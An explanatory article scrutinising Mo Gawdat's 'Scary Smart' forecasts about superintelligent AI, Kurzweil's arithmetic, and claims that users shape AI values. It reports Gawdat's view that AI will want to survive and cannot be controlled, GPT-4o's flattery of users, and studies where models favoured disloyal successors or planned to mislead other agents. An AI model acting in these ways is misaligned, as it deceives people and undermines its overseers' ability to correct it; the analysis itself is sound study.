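# Mo Gawdat's forecast in Scary Smart that AI will be a billion times smarter than humans by 2049

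## The book, its author and its two dated forecasts

*Scary Smart: The Future of Artificial Intelligence and How You Can Save Our World* is a popular book about AI by Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian-born writer and former Google executive. Bluebird, an imprint of the British publisher Pan Macmillan, released it in 2021. Gawdat argues that AI will become far more intelligent than people, that nobody can stop or control this, and that ordinary people should therefore teach AI good values through their own behaviour. He predicts that a machine will be the smartest being on Earth by 2029 and that AI will be a billion times smarter than humans by 2049.

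### A business executive's book for the general reader

Gawdat studied civil engineering in Egypt and later took an MBA. According to interview notes from the podcast Wellness Force Radio (2021), he worked mostly in sales and regional management. He began as a systems engineer at IBM Egypt and moved into government sales, then worked for NCR in Abu Dhabi, for BAT, and for seven and a half years at Microsoft. He joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets. In 2013 he moved to Google X, the company's laboratory for long-shot projects such as self-driving cars and internet balloons, where he led business strategy, planning, sales and partnerships.

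So he held a senior, non-research job inside a research lab. Introductions to him often blur this. Walker & Dunlop, an American property-finance company that interviewed him on its webcast in 2022, says he "worked on Google Brain and Waymo", Google's AI research group and its self-driving cars. He can program (he told Hugo Rifkind of The Times in 2021 that he taught himself at 14), and he saw things that outsiders didn't, including an early confidential briefing on DeepMind's programs that learned to play Atari games. He was well placed to see what Google's researchers were doing in the 2010s, but that doesn't make him an authority on what AI will be like in 2049.

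His first book, *Solve for Happy* (2017), set out a method for being happy that he had developed with his son Ali and then had to rely on when Ali died in 2014 after a botched routine operation. Rifkind found *Scary Smart* closer to that book than one might expect, because its message, after the terror, is that salvation lies within. The publisher, Pan Macmillan, quotes Gawdat as saying that the book is not for engineers or policy makers but "for you". A reviewer for the IET, Britain's professional body for engineers, called it an extended essay. The two forecasts therefore come from a work of persuasion rather than a forecasting study.

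### The robot arms

Gawdat traces his alarm to one scene at Google X. In the fullest version, which he gave Rifkind, a group of robot arms was learning to pick up children's toys. The arms fumbled for weeks. Then one picked up a yellow ball and showed it to the camera. The next day all the arms could do it, and two days after that they could pick up anything. He said children take two years to get that far. He told Walker & Dunlop that he left Google afterwards, and that he couldn't have given his warning from inside the company.

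The details vary between tellings. In AI Magazine (2023), all the arms can pick up the objects by the next day. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Gawdat called the first successful grip a coincidence, saying that if you try a million times, one try will work. This second account is much more sober and closer to how such systems learn.

Google did publish work that closely resembles this. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. Each arm had a two-finger gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera. Nobody had to label the data by hand, because each arm moved, closed its gripper and checked whether it was holding something. A neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) learned from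 those outcomes to estimate how likely a grasp was to succeed, given a camera image and a proposed movement. The arm then made the movement with the best estimate, and chose again two to five times a second as it approached the object.

These arms never went through weeks of pure failure, since even completely random movements worked on 10% to 30% of attempts, depending on the objects. Late in the data collection, the success rate was around 70%. The researchers traced the improvement by retraining the system on only part of the data. Trained on roughly the first eighth, it failed on 47.5% of its first 30 grasps at new objects. The failure rate fell to 36.7% with a quarter of the data, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. A hand-designed system failed on 50.8% in the same test. This is good progress, but far short of going from picking up one yellow ball to picking up anything in three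 days. The researchers also warned that the method probably wouldn't work for shelves, or for robots very different from the ones they had used.

One part of the story, "The next day, all the arms could do it," fairly describes how a shared update arrives. The arms shared a single network, so whatever the system learned from one arm's attempts reached all of them. In Google's announcement of the work, *Deep Learning for Robots*, Levine (2016) described a daily cycle of training the network on the latest attempts and putting it on the robots the following day, though the paper reports only four updates in all. He also made the comparison with children, who need about a year to grasp reliably and around four years for precise grips.

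It can't be shown whether this was the experiment Gawdat walked past. Levine thanked colleagues at X, and Willy Walker, who hosted the webcast, dated the yellow ball episode to 2016. A former employee recalled, in OODA Loop's *Inside Google's 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body*, that X had agreed to take in Google's robot teams a few months before January 2016, so the timing fits. But the arms in the published experiment practised on household and office items, not toys, and Google Research's *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes at least one later grasping project by Google and X. If Gawdat saw the 2016 experiment, he remembers two months of gradual gains as a few days. If he saw another, the 2016 paper is still the nearest documented case, and it doesn't support the sudden leap that frightened him.

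### Which of the book's claims carry a date

Gawdat concluded from the arms that AI systems are children who learn very fast. He arranges the argument that follows in groups of three, starting with what he calls the three inevitables. Bjorn, a games artist who reviewed the book on the site BookLab, lists them as AI will happen, it will become smarter than us, and bad things will happen, at least in the short term, because there will be mistakes. Some summaries, including the IET reviewer's, list "you can't stop it" instead of the point about mistakes.

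Gawdat argues that nobody can stop AI because its developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but the result is worse for all. If Google develops AI then Facebook has to, and if China does then America has to, and no side trusts the other enough to hold back. He told the interview site Thought Economics that people cannot expect to contain something smarter than they are, because the smartest hacker in the room always finds a way through the defences. He thinks commercial pressure makes control even harder by discouraging developers from using even the safeguards that researchers have already described.

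The next groups describe what he expects AI to be like. He expects it to have instincts, including one for survival. In *Former Google executive warns about AI's threat to mankind* (2021), he told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that AI systems will not want to perish. He also expects AI to have consciousness, emotions and ethics. His claims about the first two depend heavily on how he defines them. Leaving aside its spiritual side, he defines consciousness as awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, so a machine with access to every sensor on the planet would be more conscious than any person. He says emotion grows with mental capacity, so people feel more than jellyfish do and machines will feel more than people. When Rifkind questioned his view of consciousness, Gawdat replied that even a pebble is conscious, "of gravity". Rifkind didn't accept this, because a pebble falls but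 doesn't know that it is falling. A definition loose enough to include a pebble will certainly include a future AI, but it doesn't establish much about either. As for ethics, Gawdat thinks machines will pick up their values from the behaviour they observe, and he bases what he asks readers to do on that.

Gawdat gives years only for the second inevitable, that AI will outsmart people. He regards the first as already fulfilled. He places the mistakes only in "the short term", and the instincts and qualities are claims about intelligent machines in general. Most of the book's argument would therefore hold even if the dates were wrong. If machines overtook people in 2060 instead of 2029, the case for teaching them well would be no weaker, and there would be more time to do it.

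### Singularity, AGI and exponential growth

Gawdat uses "singularity" to mean the point at which machines become smarter than humans and the future can no longer be predicted. Elsewhere in the AI Magazine feature, he compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which the known laws of physics are of limited help. Bjorn reports that the book also counts earlier singularities, including spoken language, because no creature before it could have imagined the religion, politics and education that it led to. But Gawdat does not consider the printing press comparable to AI, because he says earlier technologies did exactly what people told them to.

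Gawdat and his reviewers use the word "singularity" loosely. By his definition it should come in 2029, when he expects the smartest being to no longer be human, but the IET reviewer places it in the middle of the century. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist on whom Gawdat relies for his dates, also places it later than 2029 and means something different by it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or choosing the next video. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. There is no agreed test for AGI, as Shortform's guide to *Scary Smart* points out, so there is a lot of room for dispute about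 whether it exists. Gawdat says it has already arrived, according to the notes to The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower*, a podcast interview from June 2026.

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If its doubling time is $T$, it is $2^{t/T}$ times its starting size after a time $t$. Gawdat calls the failure to grasp this the biggest failure of the human brain. His example, which he credits to Kurzweil, is the Human Genome Project. He says the project had sequenced 1% of the genome seven years into a planned fifteen. At a constant rate, the other 99% would take 693 more years. But if the finished share doubles every year, it passes 100% at the seventh doubling, which is about when the project finished.

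A billionfold increase takes only about 30 doublings, because $2^{30}$ is roughly 1.07 billion. That would take thirty years at one doubling a year, or twenty years at one every eight months.

### The wording of the two forecasts

Gawdat's 2029 forecast is fairly consistent across sources. He told RNZ on 12 October 2021 that "in eight years from today" the smartest being on the planet would be an artificially intelligent machine, "and we're going to be the apes". The Wellness Force notes, from three weeks later, quote him naming the year. In his 2022 interview with Walker & Dunlop he made the strongest version of the claim, that the research will produce "one machine or one brain, a conglomerate of machines" that does everything better than humans. Taken literally, this goes beyond AGI, since a system could match people at everything without beating them at everything. He presented the date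 there as the consensus of experts, although Shortform notes that he cites no specific expert for it. Shortform's other article on the book, *Is AI Smarter Than Humans?* (2024), gives his prediction as "perhaps as soon as 2029", which is noticeably softer than what he said in interviews.

The wording and date of the later forecast vary more between sources. The best-known version comes from the publisher's description of the 2021 hardback, which the bookseller Abbey's reproduces: "By 2049 AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans." Thought Economics opened its interview with almost the same sentence, but the synopsis now on Pan Macmillan's own page omits it. RNZ reported the date as "around 2050" and attributed it to experts in the field, while the Wellness Force notes give "2045 - 2049". Gawdat explained the range to Walker & Dunlop by saying that Kurzweil predicted 2045 and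 "I predict, 2049". So 2049 is Gawdat's own figure, but he treats the difference as unimportant because he expects machines to have outsmarted people long before then. None of these versions gives a unit for the billionfold comparison, and he told Thought Economics that "we don't really know what intelligence is".

In Gawdat's forecast for 2049, when AI is a billion times smarter than humans, the machine is compared to Einstein and humans to a fly. RNZ, the IET reviewer and Gawdat himself on the Walker webcast all gave the comparison this way around the time of publication. In a passage Walker quotes from the book, Gawdat asks what would keep the computers from smashing us as we smash flies if the gap is that wide. For 2029, he uses the much smaller gap between people and apes. Retellings often say he predicted that AI would be smarter than Einstein by 2029, but these early accounts don't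 support that.

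## Where the dates come from and what "a billion times smarter" could mean

Both of Gawdat's dates go back to Ray Kurzweil, and the book's chapter on the three inevitables cites three of Kurzweil's talks. In the American radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (Science Friday, 2024), Kurzweil recalled his 1999 prediction that by 2029 a computer would reach AGI and pass the Turing test, meaning that nobody could tell its conversation from a person's. He still predicted the singularity for 2045.

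Gawdat's own 2029 forecast goes beyond AGI, but the difference may not matter much in practice. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker quotes Kurzweil as saying that a computer that reaches the human level "will necessarily soar past it". The later date is odder, because Gawdat gave Willy Walker no reason for moving 2045 to 2049. In 2023, in Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, he said *Scary Smart* predicts machines a billion times smarter than us "by 2045".

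The 2029 date was not always the expert consensus that Gawdat takes it to be. Kurzweil told Science Friday that when he first proposed it, about a thousand people came to a Stanford conference on when human-level AI would arrive. He said their average guess was a hundred years, and nobody there expected it within thirty. He says everyone has since come to agree with him.

The reasoning behind the dates comes from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. Kurzweil added that success attracts money, which speeds progress up further, and that when one method runs out, a new one continues the trend. He defined the singularity as technological change so fast and profound that it ruptures human history. He thinks people can still say meaningful things about life afterwards, whereas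 Gawdat uses the word for the point where prediction fails.

### Kurzweil's sum

The billion comes from a calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it step by step. By the mid-2040s, Kurzweil expects 1,000 dollars to buy $10^{26}$ computations per second. He expects the world to spend about $10^{12}$ dollars a year on computing. The hardware produced in one year would then perform

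$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{26} = 10^{35}$$

computations per second. Kurzweil puts all living human brains together at $10^{26}$, which is ten billion people at $10^{16}$ each. Dividing one by the other gives $10^9$, or a billion.

The original billion is therefore a ratio between a year's new computers and the whole human species, not between an AI system and a person. On the same assumptions, a single 1,000-dollar computer would be ten billion times as powerful as a single brain, and the year's hardware would be $10^{19}$ times as powerful. "A billion times smarter than humans" doesn't specify what is being compared, so it could mean any of these.

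The result also depends heavily on how much computation a brain does, which nobody knows precisely. Becker notes that Kurzweil's upper estimate for fully simulating a brain is $10^{19}$ computations per second, which would shrink the billion to a million. Becker also cites a 2008 study, co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that suggested the true figure could be ten million times higher still. In that case, the hardware of 2045 would have about a tenth of humanity's capacity.

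Kurzweil expects the computing hardware produced each year to match the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, but says this won't be a singularity because the change won't be profound enough. AI Impacts doesn't see why a billionfold lead would be disruptive but parity wouldn't. The billionfold figure may give a latest date by which something dramatic should have happened, but it doesn't identify a particular event.

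The 2045 forecast depends heavily on whether growth in computing speed per dollar is accelerating, and Kurzweil has described that growth differently over time. In 2001 he wrote that it didn't make a straight line on a logarithmic graph because the growth rate was itself growing, with speed doubling every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by the time he was writing. In 2024 he called the same kind of graph "an absolutely straight line", which would mean a constant growth rate. He gave Science Friday a current figure of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or about $1.35 \times 10^{14}$ for 1,000 dollars. Reaching $10^{26}$ by 2045 would take 39 doublings from 2024, or one about every six months. With one doubling a year, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy roughly 3,000 times the capacity of all human brains, and with one every 18 months, the average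 his 1939 and 2024 figures imply, it would buy about 20 times, so both rates fall far short of a billion.

Kurzweil agrees that hardware isn't enough. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, helped by scanners whose resolution would double every year. According to Becker, the best non-invasive scans of living brains in 2024 were not noticeably better than those from 2000. Language models learned from text instead, so even if 2029 turns out to be about right, it won't be for the reason Kurzweil gave.

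Gawdat also leaves out the merger of humans with machines, an important part of Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045, as Becker quotes it, is that "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" through this merger. Kurzweil told Science Friday that people will connect their brains wirelessly to the cloud. The billion therefore describes enhanced humans. Gawdat told Thought Economics that this is "wishful thinking", since a much smarter machine would have no reason to tie itself to a biological body with all its sicknesses, and might as well choose a great ape. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil, but Gawdat keeps the same number for a different comparison, between machines and unenhanced people.

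### Thirty doublings in 28 years

If some quantity called intelligence grows exponentially, a billionfold increase between 2021 and 2049 needs 30 doublings in 28 years, or one about every 11 months. Gawdat told Thought Economics that AI's power was doubling "every year", which is close to that rate.

Growth from 2021 makes AI a billion times better than it was in 2021, when by Gawdat's own account it was less intelligent than people. For AI to be a billion times smarter than humans, the doublings have to happen after it reaches human intelligence. If it does so in 2029, only 20 years are left before 2049.

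| Doubling time | Growth from 2021 to 2049 | Growth from 2029 to 2049 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 18 months | 420,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 year | 270 million times | 1 million times |
| 8 months | 4.4 trillion times | 1.1 billion times |

The usual version of Moore's law, an observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth at that rate until 2049 would fall short of Gawdat's billionfold increase by a factor of at least 60,000.

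### Quantum computing as the way to close the gap

Gawdat relies on quantum computers for the rest. Shortform reports his view that they will make AI billions of times smarter than people. Bjorn relays the argument that quantum computers might become 16,000 times more powerful in the time Moore's law takes to deliver a factor of 16. That is about 14 doublings instead of four. If ordinary computers double in power every two years, quantum computers would double every seven months and become a billion times more powerful in about 17 years. The arithmetic therefore supports the forecast if AI can use the extra power.

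An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both, and each qubit added to a machine doubles the number of combined states the machine can represent. But measuring $n$ qubits yields only $n$ ordinary bits, so a programmer can't read off all those states. A quantum computer is faster only on problems for which someone has found a method that makes the right answers likely to appear. Becker lists cryptography, molecular modelling and certain optimisation problems as candidates, and doesn't expect quantum machines to replace ordinary computers or make computing faster overall.

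Gawdat's example is Sycamore, Google's quantum processor. He told Thought Economics that it had 57 qubits and solved "one of the most complex mathematical problems known to humanity" in 200 seconds, when the fastest ordinary computer would have taken 10,000 years. He then suggested that a quantum computer might train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in a microsecond.

The 200 seconds and the 10,000 years match what Google announced in 2019, but Sycamore used 53 qubits, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024). The description of the problem is much less accurate. Google ran random sequences of operations on the qubits and recorded a million output strings of zeros and ones, with an estimated fidelity of 0.2%. Roughly speaking, the output was almost all noise with a faint but detectable signal. Researchers chose this task because it is easy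 for a quantum processor and hard for an ordinary one. *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020) says that the task "may not have practical value" and that the 10,000 years was Google's own estimate, based on the best methods it had for ordinary computers.

By 2023 several groups had improved those methods, finding algorithms about ten billion times faster than the ones Google had used, according to *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023). Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, then beat the processor's speed. They used 1,432 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel) to produce three million samples in 86.4 seconds, where Sycamore needed 600. Since they had to match only a very noisy result, they carried out just 0.03% of the full calculation and then kept the samples that looked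 most probable. This selection raises the benchmark score without making the simulation more accurate, so their result depends partly on how Google chose to score the task. Sycamore also used less electricity, 4.3 kilowatt-hours against 13.7 for the GPUs. Still, the GPUs took about a minute and a half to do a task once estimated to take a classical computer 10,000 years, and the experiment had no bearing on training neural networks.

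AI's progress since 2021 hasn't depended on quantum computing either. Developers train and run large language models, including the one Zhao and colleagues used, on conventional chips, mostly GPUs. Gawdat was right to expect fast progress, but quantum computing, which he thought would provide most of the billionfold increase, has not noticeably contributed to that progress so far.

### IQ, computing power and task length

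None of this explains what is supposed to be a billion times greater, and Gawdat's comparisons don't either. He told Thought Economics that if people are "100% more smart" than the great ape, they still have 1% of the intelligence of the machines to come, which would make the machines a hundred times smarter than people.

In the 2023 Diary of a CEO interview, Gawdat used IQ to compare AI with humans. He put ChatGPT at 155 and Einstein at 160, said GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, and concluded that another tenfold increase would mean an IQ of 1,600, perhaps within months. The 155 probably comes from Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, which estimated ChatGPT's verbal IQ from five subtests. The 160 is a guess, because there is no record of Einstein taking an IQ test.

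Multiplying IQ scores is the bigger problem. An IQ score is a ranking. Test makers set the average at 100 and make every 15 points equal one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's results spread. The scale has no zero point that means "no intelligence", so someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Gawdat's method would give GPT-3.5 an IQ of 15.5, which nobody who had used it would believe. A score of 1,600 is 100 standard deviations above the average, while the top scorer among eight billion people should be only a little over six above it. The physicist Stephen Hsu, writing in Nautilus about genetic engineering, did equate "very roughly" 100 standard deviations with an IQ of over 1,000. His figure loosely means "far beyond anyone", but a billion times an IQ of 100 has no meaning even in that loose sense.

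Computing power at least has a proper zero, so ratios make sense. But ability doesn't grow in proportion to it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as computing power to the power $-0.05$. For a billionfold increase,

$$(10^9)^{-0.05} = 10^{-0.45} \approx 0.35,$$

so the error falls by about 65%. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitting a curve with a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is. Becker cites a similar pattern outside language. Researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia found in 2022 that exponential increases in computing brought only linear improvements in weather forecasting, protein folding, oil prospecting, chess and Go. If every doubling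 brings the same fixed gain, a billionfold increase brings 30 of those gains.

Small falls in average error can still bring large gains in what a model can do, because most words are easy to predict and much of the remaining error is in places where a model has to know a fact or follow an argument. The scaling laws show that a billion times the computing power doesn't bring a billion times the ability on any scale that people have measured, but they don't show that AI will stay close to the human level.

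Better algorithms are another source of growth, faster than Moore's law. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests and models on one numerical scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that developers can reach the same ability with a sixth of the computing. At this rate a billionfold gain takes about 12 years, well inside Gawdat's schedule. However, that gain would reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, which isn't the same as making the best model a billion times smarter. The trend also seems unlikely to last that long. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train now would need only $10^{17}$ by then, which a personal computer doing a trillion operations a second would finish in little more than a day.

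The most favourable measure for Gawdat is probably the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a billionfold increase, or about thirty more doublings, would take nine years and arrive around the end of 2035. A task of that length would take a skilled person more than 10 million working years. That is about a day's work for every employed person in the world, and it's unclear what such a task would be or how anyone would test a model on it. Hours are a real unit, unlike IQ points, but a person who can manage a ten-hour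 project isn't ten times smarter than one who can manage an hour's work.

### Whether the exponential can last

Becker's main objection to Kurzweil is that exponential trends end. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they run out of food. The top speed of human travel rose exponentially with trains, cars, aircraft and rockets until Apollo 10 returned from the Moon in May 1969, and nobody has gone faster since. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois extrapolated population growth and jokingly concluded that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth began to slow within a few years of their paper.

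Becker thinks Moore's law is going the same way. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and the cost of each one has recently gone up. Economists at Stanford and MIT found that the research effort needed to keep the rate of growth steady rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Becker calls this diminishing returns, the opposite of what Kurzweil's law describes.

Kurzweil accepts much of this. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019. He replies that integrated circuits were only the fifth technology to carry the trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each followed an S-curve of fast growth and then a plateau, but the next one took over and overall growth continued. Becker answers that nothing guarantees a successor will arrive in time. Kurzweil's own candidate in 2005 was three-dimensional computing with carbon nanotubes,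 which isn't replacing silicon, although it should have been doing so by about now.

The slowdown in transistors hasn't meant a slowdown in AI, which supports Kurzweil on this point. Developers have kept up very fast growth by other means, including better algorithms and much more spending. But spending can't grow many times faster than the economy for decades, and efficiency gains have limits too. Becker's argument doesn't establish when the growth will stop, and a trend that has included some 54 doublings since 1939 could conceivably continue for another 30. Gawdat's 2049 forecast also requires those doublings to come on schedule and to be doublings of intelligence.

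## The claim that ordinary users can teach AI good values

Gawdat's advice to readers doesn't depend on the billionfold figure. It would apply to any machine smarter than the people who made it, and the reasoning behind it comes down to four premises:

1. People can't control machines that are smarter than they are.
2. Those machines learn their values by watching how people behave.
3. Enough people can change how they behave.
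4. A machine with a good upbringing will become more ethical as it gets smarter.

Gawdat concludes in the book that users, "not the developers, are fully in charge". He usually illustrates this with Superman. He told RNZ that the baby from Krypton has powers that could serve any purpose, and that he grows up to protect people because the Kents teach him to, whereas a greedy Mr Kent would have raised a supervillain.

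### Whether control is hopeless

Gawdat told Thought Economics that he could give 200 technical reasons why nobody will solve the control problem, which is how to keep a system smarter than people doing what they want. He says developers neglect safeguards such as boxing an AI (cutting it off from the outside world) and fitting it with tripwires that shut it down if it does something forbidden. He considers AI a sentient being that people will have to appeal to.

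This may well be right about a machine that is already much smarter than people and has goals they don't share. But developers decide a great deal before that point, when they choose what a system learns from and which of its answers to reward. Gawdat can't dismiss this early influence, because his plan to raise AI well depends on it. He could fairly reply that parents shape their children without controlling the adults they become, but that leaves open who fills the role of parent for an AI.

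### What Tay, Alice and Norman learned, and from whom

Gawdat uses three notorious systems to show that AI picks up the worst of human behaviour. One was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and soon withdrew because it had begun to post racist and violent messages. According to PCWorld, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and took responsibility for not foreseeing it. Lee didn't explain the method, but many observers believed people had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then kept the phrases. If so, members of the public did supply the bad material, which makes Tay the best of Gawdat's examples. But they were a small group trying to break the program, and they could do it only because Microsoft had let strangers' messages change what Tay said.

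Yandex, the Russian internet company, launched its assistant Alice in October 2017. Within two weeks users were complaining that Alice's answers approved of domestic violence and said "enemies of the people" should be shot, according to The Telegraph's *Russian AI chatbot found supporting Stalin and violence two weeks after launch* (2017). Gawdat says Alice became pro-Stalin within days, as if it had fallen into bad company. But MIT Technology Review's *In Russia, there's an AI helper that makes fun of you* reported that Alice had learned from web conversations, news articles and some Russian literature. Yandex chose that material. Misha Bilenko, the company's head of machine intelligence, said in Chatbots Magazine's *The Yandex Chatbot* (2017) that his team had spent a lot of time managing the content and had blacklisted some terms and phrases. Users could flag bad answers, which helped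 Yandex correct them. So ordinary users had some influence on Alice, but through a channel the company had built to improve Alice's manners.

MIT Media Lab's *Norman* describes a program that writes captions for images. Its makers deliberately trained it on captions from a Reddit forum about death, then showed it Rorschach inkblots and compared its answers with those of a network trained on a standard set of images. They wanted to show that the same method gives very different results with different data. Gawdat told RNZ that the program became a psychopath by reading the dark side of Reddit, but a program trained only on captions about death can't produce any other kind. The experiment is good evidence both that data matter and that whoever picks the data decides the result.

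### What models learn from public writing

Developers build today's chatbots in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, mostly by people who never thought of it as teaching material. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which answers receive numerical rewards and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well.

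The best support for Gawdat's idea comes from research on pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards. The researchers gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting one, such as making a successor model loyal to the current model instead of to the developers.

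On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while the same amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones made no difference. The benefit of the good examples remained after post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

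The experiment tested small models on two-option questions, with one training run per condition, so its percentages don't carry over to the leading chatbots. It does show that what people write can affect how a model behaves. But it varied writing about AI, while Gawdat mostly worries about rudeness and vanity on social media. *Scary Smart* itself contains some stories in which machines crush people like flies, and these are closer to what the filter removed.

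Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, came closer to testing Gawdat's claim by varying how a model's training data portrayed people. They further trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on four sets of about 12,000 invented documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. All four sets covered the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI, but each gave those people a different motive, such as helping others or exploiting them.

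The copy that had read about exploitative users saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. In a game where players can send money to a partner who may return some of it, this copy sent $0.08 to a person with a record of cheating and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In a simulated fishery, five AI agents share a lake and run out of fish if they catch too many. One agent running this copy, placed among four unmodified ones, kept all 15 groups from lasting the year, and in every run its private notes contained plans to mislead the others.

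So a model trained on text describing people as selfish can end up treating them worse, much as Gawdat says. Training on text describing people as kind had less impressive effects. Groups made up entirely of agents with this training kept the fishery going for the full year in 6 of 15 runs, while groups of the unmodified model did so in all five of theirs. The model with this training also sent 4.30 dollars out of 10 to a person with ten exploitative exchanges on record, which looks more like gullibility than good values. In both cases the model learned from descriptions of users, without observing any. A company's report on how criminals misuse its chatbot could therefore matter more than millions of polite conversations that never enter a training set.

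### The developers' rules and the thumbs-up button

Post-training gives developers a much more direct say in a model's values. Anthropic, for instance, publishes the principles it wants its model Claude to follow. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In the Superman comparison, users are closer to the other residents of Smallville, while the people who write such documents and decide which answers to reward are much more like the Kents.

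Users take part in post-training when developers use their ratings, and in 2025 this went wrong. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users liked it in comparison tests and OpenAI went ahead.

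Ordinary people helped to change one of the world's most popular AI models here, which counts in Gawdat's favour. They rewarded answers they liked at the time, and their clicks together helped to make the model flatter people. But clicking on a pleasant answer isn't bad behaviour, so it isn't clear that better-mannered users would have prevented this. OpenAI also decided how much the clicks would count, and it admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

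### How many people would have to change

Gawdat's instructions are mostly about what to click, buy and praise. In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, an extract from the book, he tells readers to ignore recommended content and ads, never to like anything they know is fake, and to speak up for useful AI such as translation tools and self-driving cars. He avoids videos of women doing squats because they filled his feed after he clicked on a few. This is good advice for dealing with a recommendation system, which learns what each person will click on, but it doesn't teach the system right from wrong. He also lets repeated ads run to use up the advertiser's budget and "confuse the AI", which fits poorly with the idea of setting a good example for a child.

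Some of Gawdat's other advice relies on what consumers choose to buy. He argues that if everyone refused to buy the next iPhone until it brought a real benefit, Apple would create something people need. Perhaps it would, but Apple's developers would still be the ones changing the product, so this hardly supports the claim that users, rather than developers, are in charge.

Gawdat admits that his own habits make no difference to the bigger picture, because so few people share them. A rough calculation for written text agrees with him. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day for a year produces 365,000 words, or about half a million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Yang and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, put the pretraining data for Alibaba's Qwen3 models at about 36 trillion tokens. One person's share of that would be

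$$\frac{5 \times 10^{5}}{3.6 \times 10^{13}} \approx \frac{1}{72{,}000{,}000}.$$

To reach the 1% that Tice and colleagues used, about 720,000 people would each have to write 1,000 words a day about well-behaved AI, and a developer would have to include every word. That is only about one person in 11,000, but developers can produce the text far more easily. The researchers had other AI models generate some 11 billion tokens for their experiments, as much as 22,000 people would write in a year at that rate. They also found that timing matters, which only a developer can control. When they added half a billion tokens of good examples at the very end of pretraining, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they spread about ten times as many tokens over the whole run.

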